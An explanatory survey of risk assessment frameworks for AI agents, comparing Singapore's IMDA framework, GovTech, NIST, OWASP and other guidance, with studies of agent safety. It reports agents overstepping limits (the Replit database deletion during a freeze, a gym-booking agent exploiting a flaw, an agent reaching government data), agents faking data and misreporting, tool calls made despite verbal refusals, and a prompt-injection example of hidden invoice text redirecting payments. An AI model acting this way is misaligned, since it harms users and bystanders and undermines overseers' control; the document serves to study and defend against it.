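# Risk assessment frameworks for AI agents: how they define risk, rate it and are taken up by firms

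## What risk means for an AI agent

A risk assessment framework for AI agents is a method for judging how much harm a particular agent could do, how likely that harm is, and what limits the agent therefore needs. An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal that a user has set. For example, a chatbot asked about an overdue bill writes an answer, while an agent can find the bill, check it and pay it.

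Governments, standards groups and researchers have published risk assessment frameworks for AI agents since 2025. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the fullest, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in January and revised it in May. The digital ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), attributes the new risks to agents' access to sensitive data and their ability to change things, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on an exact definition of an agent. Some software agents follow fixed rules and contain no language model, but the framework concentrates on those that run on generative AI.

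### The parts of an agent

IMDA lists eight parts of an agent, and an agent that handles invoices in a company's accounts office has all of them. Its model is a language model that reads each incoming email and works out what to do next. Its instructions, written by the company in plain language, are to match every invoice to a purchase order and to ask a person about anything over $5,000. Its memory holds information it may need later, such as earlier correspondence with a supplier. Planning and reasoning is the model's ability to turn "deal with this invoice" into steps, from opening the attachment to scheduling the payment. The agent carries out these steps with tools, which here are a mailbox search and connections to the ledger and the bank. Protocols are shared technical conventions through which agents communicate with tools and with each other, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol,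 which links agents to tools.

The remaining parts are controls and logging and monitoring. Controls limit what the agent can do. For example, access controls keep it out of the payroll files, guardrails stop a payment to an unfamiliar account, and a rule requires a person to approve large sums. Logging and monitoring record what the agent did so that somebody can later reconstruct it. IMDA added both to its list of core parts only in the May version.

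Most of the underlying faults are old. Agents inherit the security holes of ordinary software and the flaws of language models, including hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up false information. A hallucinated figure in a chat is only a wrong sentence, but the invoice agent may pass that figure to the bank.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA, citing the World Economic Forum, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The invoice agent's action-space grows when the company gives it write access to the ledger instead of read access. Its autonomy grows when the company replaces a step-by-step procedure with "use your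 judgment", or stops asking a clerk to approve each payment. Several published scales grade autonomy more finely.

IMDA illustrates the pair with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
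| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose problems; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests, and deploys features and fixes on its own |

An agent that can read files but not change them cannot corrupt the code, however badly it reasons. If the agent can change files with a person's approval at each step, safety depends on how carefully that person checks each change. IMDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well in the past, can weaken such checks.

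Approvals also blur the line between action-space and autonomy. A rule that a clerk must confirm payments looks like a permission on the payment tool, but IMDA counts human involvement under autonomy. An assessor who lists the rule under both credits one safeguard twice. Action-space is also hard to define for a computer use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. The agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so an assessor learns little about its abilities from a list of its tools.

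### Three definitions of risk

The common definitions of risk come from both voluntary guidance and binding rules. Voluntary guidance is a published framework that no one is legally required to follow, while a binding rule is a legal duty that an authority or a court can punish someone for breaking.

Singapore's framework is guidance, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In the framework, IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood (how probable it is that the risk materialises) and impact (how severe the harm is if it does). The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. Suppose the invoice agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of misdirecting $10,000, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of misdirecting $1 million. Each risk has an average loss of $100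 a year. A firm that multiplies likelihood by impact will treat them as equal, while a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million will not. Both approaches fit the definition. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the agent's benefits separately, after they have assessed the risk.

The EU's AI Act is a binding law whose duties depend on how risky a system is. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is close to Singapore's wording, and an assessor could use the same worksheet for both. Neither definition specifies how to combine probability and severity. The article does not define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" shows which harms the legislators had in mind: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement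 of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Most of these fall on people outside the firm that runs the system.

*Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be positive or negative. The possibility that the invoice agent pays early and earns a discount is therefore part of the risk under ISO 31000, but not under the AI Act. The definition also ties risk to somebody's objectives, in practice usually the organisation's own. Suppose the agent queries invoices from small foreign suppliers more often than others, so those suppliers wait longer for their money. The company has a risk in ISO's sense only if its objectives include fair treatment of suppliers or something that depends on it,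 such as the company's reputation. The harm-based definitions are therefore a safer starting point for judging an agent whose actions affect outsiders.

ISO's definition of likelihood is more useful than its definition of risk. It covers any chance of something happening, whether measured or only judged, and whether expressed in numbers or words. Few firms have run an agent long enough to measure how often it fails, so estimates of likelihood will often rely on judgment.

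### What can go wrong

IMDA names five harmful outcomes. Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or producing flawed code. Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions treat people or groups unjustly, for instance in choosing vendors, paying out grants or hiring. Data breaches expose sensitive data or, as IMDA stresses, wrongly alter it. Disruption to connected systems can occur when an agent deletes a production codebase or overloads another system with requests.

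Real cases usually fall into more than one category. In October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited three cases, which are described in The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, calls this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. A Meta agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Another agent, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist.

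The gym case is small, but it is the most instructive of these. The agent was working towards its user's goal when it did the damage, and the person who lost a place had no part in the arrangement. The outcome might even count as a success if judged only by the user's objectives.

Assessors also need terms for the steps between a fault and a harm. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides most of them in a framework that comes partly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. A failure mode is the way an agent goes wrong, and a hazard is the harmful result. A control makes a failure less likely or limits its impact, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

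The meaning of "hazard" varies. Safety engineers commonly use it for the source of a harm, which ISO calls a "risk source", so one list of hazards may contain sources of harm and another the harms that result from them.

Suppose an attacker sends the invoice agent an invoice with hidden text that tells it to replace a supplier's bank details, a trick known as prompt injection. The failure mode is manipulation from outside, and the hazard is that the supplier's payment goes to the attacker. As a control, the company has a clerk confirm every change of bank details. The residual risk is that a busy clerk confirms the false one. Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even after several controls, partly because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones.

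### Why testing the model's answers is not enough

According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, much current AI testing focuses on the safety of the underlying models and neglects the reliability of the complete applications built on them. This is a serious gap for agents, because the same model carries different risks in different settings.

Suppose the model misreads an invoice for $1,400 as $14,000. If it has read-only access, it reports the wrong figure to a clerk, who may notice the error. If it can write to the ledger, it leaves a false entry that someone has to find and correct. If it can make payments, it overpays the supplier by $12,600, and the company has to ask for the money back. The model is equally error-prone in all three cases, so a test of its reading accuracy would give the same score.

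*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents in finance, rates impact on a ten-point scale according to what an agent can do. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a person with the authority to make consequential decisions scores 5, and one that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. An agent's access also affects the likelihood of harm. An agent that reads only an internal archive is far less exposed to prompt injection than one that opens mail from strangers.

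The evidence so far suggests that testing a model's behaviour in conversation is not enough to show that it will be safe with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with harmful requests and mock tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even with explicit safety instructions, 219 such cases remained in several thousand runs.

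How alarming this is depends partly on the scoring. Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal by the model's last message, after all tool calls had ended, and counted a case only if that message leaked no planted personal data. So some of these models may have opened the records before declining to pass them on. A refusal that late still prevents part of the harm when the tool can only read data, but none of it when the tool makes payments.

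Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets, with each request appearing once as plain chat and twice with tools available, and tested them on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Qwen3-14B had one of the highest refusal rates in chat, about 75%. Command R 7B did best because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

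These figures don't predict how a commercial agent would behave. The models are small by current standards and had no planning module or memory. The prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the access. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25% to 3% but helped some other models less, and Qwen3-14B's rate was still 39%. For an assessor, the size of the gap matters less than how unpredictably it varied. It did not follow model size or the refusal rate in chat, so a chat test could not have predicted it.

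The testing guide for agents that Singapore's IMDA released in October 2026 covers the whole course of a task. The guide directs testers to look at which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way and whether it kept to its permissions, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*.

Even that assumes testers know roughly what the agent will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that conventional risk management requires a complete list of activities before a system is approved, and no one can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Organisations usually respond by restricting what the agent can do until it fits the old procedure. The paper suggests that the agent could instead submit each plan for approval, or build up a record over time, as an apprentice does.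 It acknowledges that the comparison with an apprentice is limited, because no one can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for what it did.

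## How frameworks divide up agent risk

Writers on AI agents use "dimension" in two senses. Singapore's four dimensions are areas of practice that a firm should cover, such as human accountability. In other frameworks, a dimension is a property of the agent that an assessor rates on a scale, such as how easily someone can undo its actions. A firm that rates an agent's reversibility from 1 to 5 still has to decide who should approve the agent's payments. "Practice area" and "scoring dimension" are clearer names for the two senses.

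Other frameworks start from the parts of the system, from possible attacks or from how agentic the system is. The starting point largely determines which risks an assessor finds.

### Practice areas

IMDA sorts its advice into four practice areas. First, a firm assesses and bounds the risks by choosing suitable tasks and limiting the agent's tools and permissions. Second, it makes humans meaningfully accountable by deciding who is responsible for what and which steps need a person's approval. Third, it implements technical controls and processes, including guardrails during development and monitoring after launch. Fourth, it enables end-user responsibility by telling users what the agent can do and training them to oversee it. IMDA treats this as a cycle, so a firm that finds an anomaly during monitoring should return to its risk assessment.

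IMDA applied all four areas to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps such as Telegram and that was released with few security controls. Under risk assessment, IMDA advises firms to keep the default version of OpenClaw out of critical systems and to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one all-powerful agent. Under accountability, it prefers approvals that the system enforces to approvals requested in a prompt, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. Under technical controls, it advises testers to attempt forbidden actions to see whether the limits hold. For end users, it mainly recommends training.

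The May revision, version 1.5, followed feedback on version 1.0 from more than 60 companies. IMDA kept the four areas and added risks that arise between agents, for example when a customer support agent grants refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent blocks them. It also added system complexity and outside suppliers to the factors in a risk assessment, and distinguished companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them. It advised firms to track how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how long the reviewers take to respond.

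A firm that follows the framework starts with a planned use and ends by assigning responsibilities to its managers, engineers and staff. This process does not give the firm a complete list of what could go wrong. IMDA calls its list of risk factors non-exhaustive, and two firms could cover all four areas yet look for quite different failures.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in January 2023, has the same limitation. It has four functions: Govern (set policies and roles), Map (establish the context and identify risks), Measure (analyse and test) and Manage (treat the risks and respond to incidents). Govern overlaps with human accountability in Singapore's framework, and Map and Measure overlap with its risk assessment and testing, but no function deals specifically with end users. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon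 Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) objects that the functions describe what an organisation does, not how a system behaves. A firm can carry out all four without learning which risks to look for.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity adapted the NIST framework to agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists some of the actions in Berkeley's profile. Under Govern, firms should treat an agent as a tool under human oversight and avoid calling it an "AI employee". Under Map, they should define several tiers of risk below the "red lines" they will not cross, using measurable categories based on what the system can do. Under Measure, they should consider benchmarks as a first step. Under Manage, they should give agents the least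 access the task requires and have the system flag high-risk or novel behaviour for human review.

Critics disagree about how far the Berkeley profile departs from older frameworks. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), the profile identifies real risks, such as agents that subvert oversight or copy themselves, but then proposes controls that depend on those risks not occurring. The article attributes this flaw to an approach designed for single models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by contrast, counts the profile among the frameworks that examine how an agent reaches an outcome, including its plans and choice of tools. The profile's listed actions partly support the second view, since limits on access and alerts about novel behaviour apply while an agent is working. The Stanford objection is strongest for controls that the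 agent could change or switch off.

### Elements of the system

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, by Khoo and colleagues, starts by dividing an agentic system into three kinds of element. Components are the parts of a single agent: its language model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how the builders connect several agents, what roles and permissions they assign, and what they monitor. Capabilities are what the system can do on its own, and the framework lists 13, from planning and web search to business transactions and running code.

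Focusing on capabilities instead of individual tools saves work, because a list of controls for every tool would be long and soon out of date. Several products offer web search and pose much the same risk, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read and change code.

To write a risk statement, the assessor joins an element to a failure mode and a hazard. For the invoice agent, which can write to the company's ledger, this takes three steps:

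1. **Choose the element.** Writing to the ledger belongs to the capability "file and data management".
2. **Choose the failure mode.** There are three: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Here the agent misreads an invoice, so the failure is its own.
3. **Choose the hazard.** There are nine categories, which include breaches of data security, discriminatory content and harm to users. A false entry corrupts the company's records, so the hazard concerns data.

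In GovTech's format, this risk reads, "Overwriting correct ledger entries with misread figures is a security risk (data) caused by agent failure of the file and data management capability."

The remedy depends on the failure mode. If the ledger software accepts entries without checking the agent's permissions, the fault is in a tool, and a more accurate model would not help. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, the company needs to filter what the agent reads.

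Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 possible combinations. Many would be meaningless, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that have academic research or a real case behind them. This makes the list manageable, but a firm that applies the rule strictly will leave out any failure that nobody has yet written about.

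The draft register starts with 18 baseline risks, which come from components and design and apply to every system. The other risks depend on the system's capabilities. Khoo and colleagues found 38 applicable risks for a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web, and 48 for a coding tool that builds and deploys web apps. The firm then rates each risk to decide which ones need controls.

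The method works less well for risks that come from a combination of capabilities. An agent that can read confidential files and also send email can leak the files, though neither ability is enough alone. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations are a common source of residual risk. They also note that their framework has worked examples but no empirical evaluation, so nobody has shown that teams catch more problems when they use it.

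### Continuous scales

A register describes an agent at one moment. In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that regulators and firms should also track how a system changes, and propose three axes for doing so. Decision authority ranges from systems that only advise to those with decision rights. Process autonomy is how far the system operates without human supervision. Accountability configuration is how responsibility is distributed, including what redress people have when the system fails.

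These terms don't match Singapore's. IMDA also calls action-space "authority" and autonomy "decision-making", so "decision authority" could refer to either. Accountability is a different kind of axis from the other two, because it depends more on the organisation around the agent than on the agent.

To show how the axes interact, Engin and Hand describe a financial algorithm that runs with little supervision. It has high autonomy but low authority if it flags possible fraud for a person to review. If it declines transactions automatically, it needs stronger safeguards, even though it may be looking for the same patterns.

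They also name four thresholds at which oversight should change:

- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- People can no longer follow how the system works and have to judge it by its results.
- The system's recommendations turn into decisions.
- Behaviour emerges from many systems together, so checking each one separately is no longer enough.

A system may cross a threshold without any formal decision. In one example, clinicians come to trust an advisory tool so much that they rarely overrule it. The tool then has high authority in practice, while the accountability arrangements still assume that a doctor decides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this diagnosis some support, noting that firms are moving towards agents that earn autonomy through their performance and that governance frameworks and regulation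 have yet to catch up.

Users of this approach regularly supply measurements, such as how often clinicians overrule the tool, and learn where the tool sits on each axis and which way it is moving. Khoo and colleagues object that the approach works only if someone can quantify the axes accurately and calibrate the thresholds, both of which are hard. Engin and Hand concede that validated measures still have to be developed, but reply that economists also constructed GDP from many components and that lenders routinely move the cut-off on a credit score.

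The reply shows that the axes could be measured, but not how to calibrate them. Lenders can set a sensible cut-off because they later see which borrowers default. Few firms have a comparable record of agent failures. The measurements can also be ambiguous. If a clerk used to reject 5% of the invoice agent's payments and now rejects 0.5%, the agent may have improved, or the clerk may have stopped reading. The company could plant a few errors to find out which. For now, the axes are better for detecting changes than for deciding when a rule should apply.

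### Threats

Security specialists ask how an attacker could misuse an agent. The best-known lists come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guides to common software weaknesses. Its *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025) covers attacks on an agent's reasoning, memory, tools and identity, as well as on human oversight and the links between agents. IMDA takes three examples from this field, namely tool misuse, memory poisoning (an attacker plants false information in what the agent stores) and privilege compromise (the agent gains access it should not have). In December 2025 OWASP added a top ten for agentic applications, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe as the work of a large community of practitioners.

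To use such a list, a team needs a map of its system. IMDA recommends taint tracing, or following untrusted data through every step. For the invoice agent, the trace starts at an email attachment and may lead through the model to a supplier's bank details and then to a payment. This produces a set of attack paths, each with places where the company could block it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, offers a more elaborate method called MAESTRO. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes it as an analysis in layers, from the underlying model up to networks of agents.

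Khoo and colleagues consider this kind of analysis too complex for developers without security training, and note that the remedies rely heavily on human oversight. Threat lists also barely cover harm that involves no attacker. For example, an invoice agent with no security flaw can still keep small foreign suppliers waiting.

Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States cast a wider net in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote together, has five categories of risk, each with a scenario:

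| Category | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Privilege** | The agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool linked to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| **Design and configuration** | The firm sets the system up insecurely | An attacker takes over a scheduling component that had broad access from the start, and moves from customer accounts to billing and refunds |
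| **Behaviour** | The agent acts in harmful or unexpected ways | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
| **Structural** | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass a vague task back and forth until the system strains, then accept each other's false outputs and pick a malicious tool |
| **Accountability** | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a faulty payment, and scattered logs don't reveal which of them erred |

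The behaviour category includes failures that involve no attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.

The categories overlap considerably. In the procurement scenario, the firm checked permissions only when it first deployed the agent, which is a configuration fault. The logs then made the attacker's actions look legitimate, which is an accountability problem. A firm can use the table as a checklist, but it would learn little from counting incidents by category.

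The agencies' advice is stricter than Singapore's. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler solution would be enough. They also recommend that firms bar agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs. These measures partly answer the Stanford objection to the Berkeley profile, because they put some controls out of the agent's reach. Structural risks are harder to deal with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* finds that developers have more mature tools where they can borrow from established security engineering, but that many problems remain open in multi-agent security and in the supply chain for agents' components.

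### Degrees of agency

In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, Fina criticises existing methods for assessing what a model can do but neglecting how an agent behaves over time. The AI Agent Risk Management Framework (AARMF), for developers of agents built on language models, rates each risk by four properties that make a system an agent, which it calls "pillars". Autonomy is how far the agent works without people. Efficacy is how much effect it can have on the world, given its abilities and environment. Goal directedness is the complexity of the objectives it can form, pursue and revise. Generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) lists almost the same four properties under the name "agentic profiles", as a way to match the strictness of governance to the agent.

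Developers document the agent and its intended use, then identify, analyse and reduce the risks. They revise the assessment when the agent or its setting changes, and specify who has the authority to decide. Fina's example is a simulated companion to which users become so emotionally attached that their real relationships suffer. This risk scores high on goal directedness, because the agent keeps inventing ways to hold the user's interest, and high on autonomy, because it starts conversations unprompted. Averaged over the four pillars, the risk is rated high. After the developers disclose that the companion is a computer program, cap the depth of the relationship and set boundaries, the rating falls to medium.

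The example covers a harm that a list of attacks would miss, but it is not clear why disclosure should lower the score. Knowing that the companion is a program may well make a user safer, but it doesn't make the program less autonomous or general. Averaging the scores can also understate the risk. An invoice agent that makes payments unsupervised could score high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality and goal directedness, because it does only one simple job. Its average would be moderate even though it could empty the account.

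The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, places systems on a single scale with four levels, from "no agency", for systems that only read data and follow fixed paths, to "full agency", for systems that start tasks themselves. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, Huang (2025) objects that this scale merges what an agent may do with how independently it does it. An agent that reads data around the clock without supervision and an agent that changes data with approval for every step pose different risks, and neither is a higher level of the other. Huang also rejects the label "no agency", since an agent with read-only access still chooses what to look up and can expose confidential data.

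Huang proposes a grid with three kinds of access (read, write, or both) and three levels of independence. Separating access from independence is sound, and matches IMDA's distinction between action-space and autonomy, but the grid itself is less convincing. Huang classes an agent that manages server configurations as "write-only", although it reads configuration files to detect unwanted changes. He also calls a read-only fraud detection agent inherently less risky than an agent that writes with human approval, but his own scoring model gives the fraud detection agent the higher score. The grid also leaves out how sensitive the data is and how much damage a change would do.

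### Where general frameworks leave agents out

In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the audit company Eticas compared 18 frameworks with their own list of AI risks. They recorded whether each framework had a close match, a weaker match or no match for each of eight categories. Bias and fairness had a close match in 12 frameworks, but agentic AI had one in only five. The EU AI Act and NIST's framework had weaker matches for agentic AI, and the other 11 had none. Those 11 include the OECD's AI principles and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

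The paper attributes the gap to timing. Lawmakers and standards bodies work in cycles of several years, while agents came into wide use within about 18 months. Its text says every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later, but its table also credits AIR 2024, a catalogue of 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies, with direct coverage. So timing explains most, but not all, of the pattern.

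The paper discloses that Eticas sells audits, and the company's own auditors judged the matches by hand. They compared each framework with Eticas's category, which covers autonomous actions, tool use and the interaction of several agents. A framework that deals with an agent's permissions under general security could therefore appear to have a gap. A law can also cover agents without a match. Fina, who is critical of the EU AI Act, accepts that its category of "AI systems" is broad enough to include them. The 18 frameworks do not include Singapore's, GovTech's, the AARMF or the cyber agencies' guidance, so the comparison shows a gap in the general frameworks, not in the whole field.

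The gap still matters in practice because auditors often certify against general frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation has policies and a procedure for assessing impact, not what a system does under test. An auditor could follow it carefully without testing whether the invoice agent can be made to pay the wrong supplier. Galdon Clavell and colleagues advise auditors of agents to supplement the standard with a source written for agents, such as OWASP's list.

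## What makes an agent's failures more harmful

IMDA lists five factors that affect how severe the harm is when an agent fails. They describe the agent's task and access, so a firm can assess them before the agent starts work. All five date from January 2026, and IMDA expanded four of them in May.

### Singapore's five impact factors

The first factor is how much error the agent's field and task can tolerate. IMDA contrasts an agent that summarises internal meetings, where a small error rarely matters, with one that executes financial transactions, which have to be exact. In May it told firms to also consider how many business processes the agent supports and how critical they are. If the invoice agent's ledger entries also feed the company's cash forecast and tax return, one failure disrupts three processes.

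Access to sensitive data can make an agent's failures more harmful. An agent that needs customers' personal details could expose them, a risk that doesn't arise if it sees only public information. Version 1.5 adds persistent memory, which lets an agent keep sensitive data from one session to the next. A customer's bank details could surface months later in a conversation with somebody else, and an attacker who got into the memory could find many customers' details at once.

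Access to external systems lets a failure spread beyond the firm. An agent that sends data to other companies' software can leak it to them, or disrupt their systems with too many requests. IMDA considers an agent safer if it has only internal tools, or tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot affect other systems. Access to external systems is the only factor that IMDA did not change in May. It is also among the factors that make failure more likely, because outside systems expose the agent to attack.

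The scope of an agent's actions depends on whether it can change data or only read it, and on how many different things it can do. Read access is enough to overwhelm a database with inefficient queries, an example Khoo and colleagues give, so IMDA is not quite right that an agent that can only read from a database cannot affect it. In January, IMDA compared agents that have many tools with agents that have few. The May version compares many actions with few, which is better because a computer use agent can do a great deal with one tool.

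Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the agent's changes. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. In May, IMDA added that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers downstream obligations, such as a contract or a sale. If a purchasing agent orders 500 chairs by mistake, the company can delete the order from its own records in seconds, but the supplier may still insist on payment.

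### Technical and practical reversibility

An action such as ordering chairs can be reversible in one sense and not in another. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical reversibility, which is whether someone can restore the data, from practical reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo the consequences in the world. Moving a file to a recycle bin is reversible in both senses. Posting confidential information on a public website can't be reversed in practice, because people may copy it before the owner deletes the post.

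IMDA's point about contracts moves its framework towards the practical test, but the framework considers reversibility only for agents that can modify data or systems. If a read-only agent shows a patient's record to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure, even though the agent has modified nothing. Assessors should ask about practical reversibility for every agent, including read-only ones.

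AURA-Eval is a test of whether agents adapt to risk, and reversibility is one of the six "risk mechanisms" it varies. GovTech's framework has four criteria for judging impact. The three lists match only roughly:

| Question about a failure | IMDA | Khoo and colleagues (GovTech) | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does an error matter here? | Domain and use case | Domain; use case | Harm intensity |
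| How sensitive is the data or person affected? | Access to sensitive data | Data sensitivity | Target susceptibility |
| How much else depends on the affected system? | Criticality of processes, under domain | System criticality | System dependency |
| Can the agent reach outside systems? | Access to external systems | – | – |
| What can the agent change? | Scope of actions | – | – |
| How many people or things does the action touch? | – | – | Scale |
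| Can anyone stop the action before it takes effect? | Under likelihood, as autonomy | – | Oversight |
| Can anyone undo it afterwards? | Reversibility | – | Reversibility |

GovTech covers external access and scope elsewhere, in its list of capabilities. The lack of a criterion for reversibility is more serious. A team that followed the four criteria exactly could give the same impact rating to deleting a database with a backup and deleting one without.

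Shang and colleagues also set rules to keep their mechanisms from overlapping. Backups count towards reversibility, not the target's susceptibility, and failures that spread to dependent systems count towards dependency, not scale. Under these rules, permanently deleting a cache of unimportant temporary files is irreversible but still trivial, because it affects nothing sensitive and irreversibility only worsens actions that are already harmful.

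### Whether agents respond to higher stakes

If agents reliably double-checked before taking steps that are hard to undo, as careful employees do, a firm could worry less about the impact factors. AURA-Eval is one of the few attempts to test whether agents do this.

Shang and colleagues began with 157 recorded agent tasks that involved accidental risks, with no attacker. They cut each recording at the point where the risk appeared and, in some cases, again just before the agent acted. An AI model then rewrote the situation to change one feature at a time, such as the number of people affected, without changing the agent's earlier steps. Three models reviewed each rewrite. Where possible, the researchers also made two versions of a scenario, one in which the agent could safely do what the user asked and one in which it could not. This produced 1,249 test items. Twenty models each wrote the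 agent's next thought and action, and a panel of three AI judges labelled the action safe or unsafe. These labels are imperfect. On 84 responses that people also labelled, a similar panel of five judges agreed with the human labels 79% of the time.

The models in the test acted unsafely far more often when there was no safe way to fulfil the request and they needed to stop, ask or suggest something else. The leading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% when none did. For the general open-weight models, most of them fairly small, the figures were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%.

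The agents reacted differently to higher stakes depending on which feature changed. In one scenario, a user had asked for the computer to shut down at midnight, and a warning appeared that a video editor was still running and work might be lost. The agent shut the computer down anyway. When the program at risk was a database migration instead, the agent recognised the danger and waited. But when the shutdown ran without a confirmation prompt, the agent told the user to save any open work and did not stop the shutdown.

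The wider results fit this pattern. Across a selection of models, in scenarios with no safe way to comply, unsafe actions averaged 38% when the direct harm was greater, 41% when the target was more vulnerable, 57% when the action affected more people or things, and 60% when nobody could intercept it. These averages come from different sets of scenarios, so a fairer comparison is how many of the cases a model originally handled safely became unsafe after the change. When the action affected more people or things, 14 of 78 such cases became unsafe (18%), which suggests that the 57% average came largely from scenarios that models already handled badly. When nobody could intercept the action, 45 of 86 became unsafe (52%), ranging from 2 of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8 of 9 for Qwen3 32B.

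The oversight result rests on small numbers, and the altered scenarios did not always change oversight alone. In one example, a user asks an agent to check a customer list for sensitive data before sending it to a marketing agency. Eight of nine models acted safely. In the altered version, the user approves the transfer in advance, calls the file standard marketing contact information and is then unavailable. All nine models sent it. The user's absence removed oversight, but the permission and the reassuring description could also explain the change. Even so, a firm can't assume that an agent will become more careful when nobody is there to catch its mistakes. The firm has to set limits through the agent's access and the systems around it.

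### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds apps from instructions in ordinary language. He blogged about it on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025). By the eighth day he was complaining of unrequested changes and made-up data, but Tom's Hardware recounts that he still seemed positive about the tool overall.

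On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

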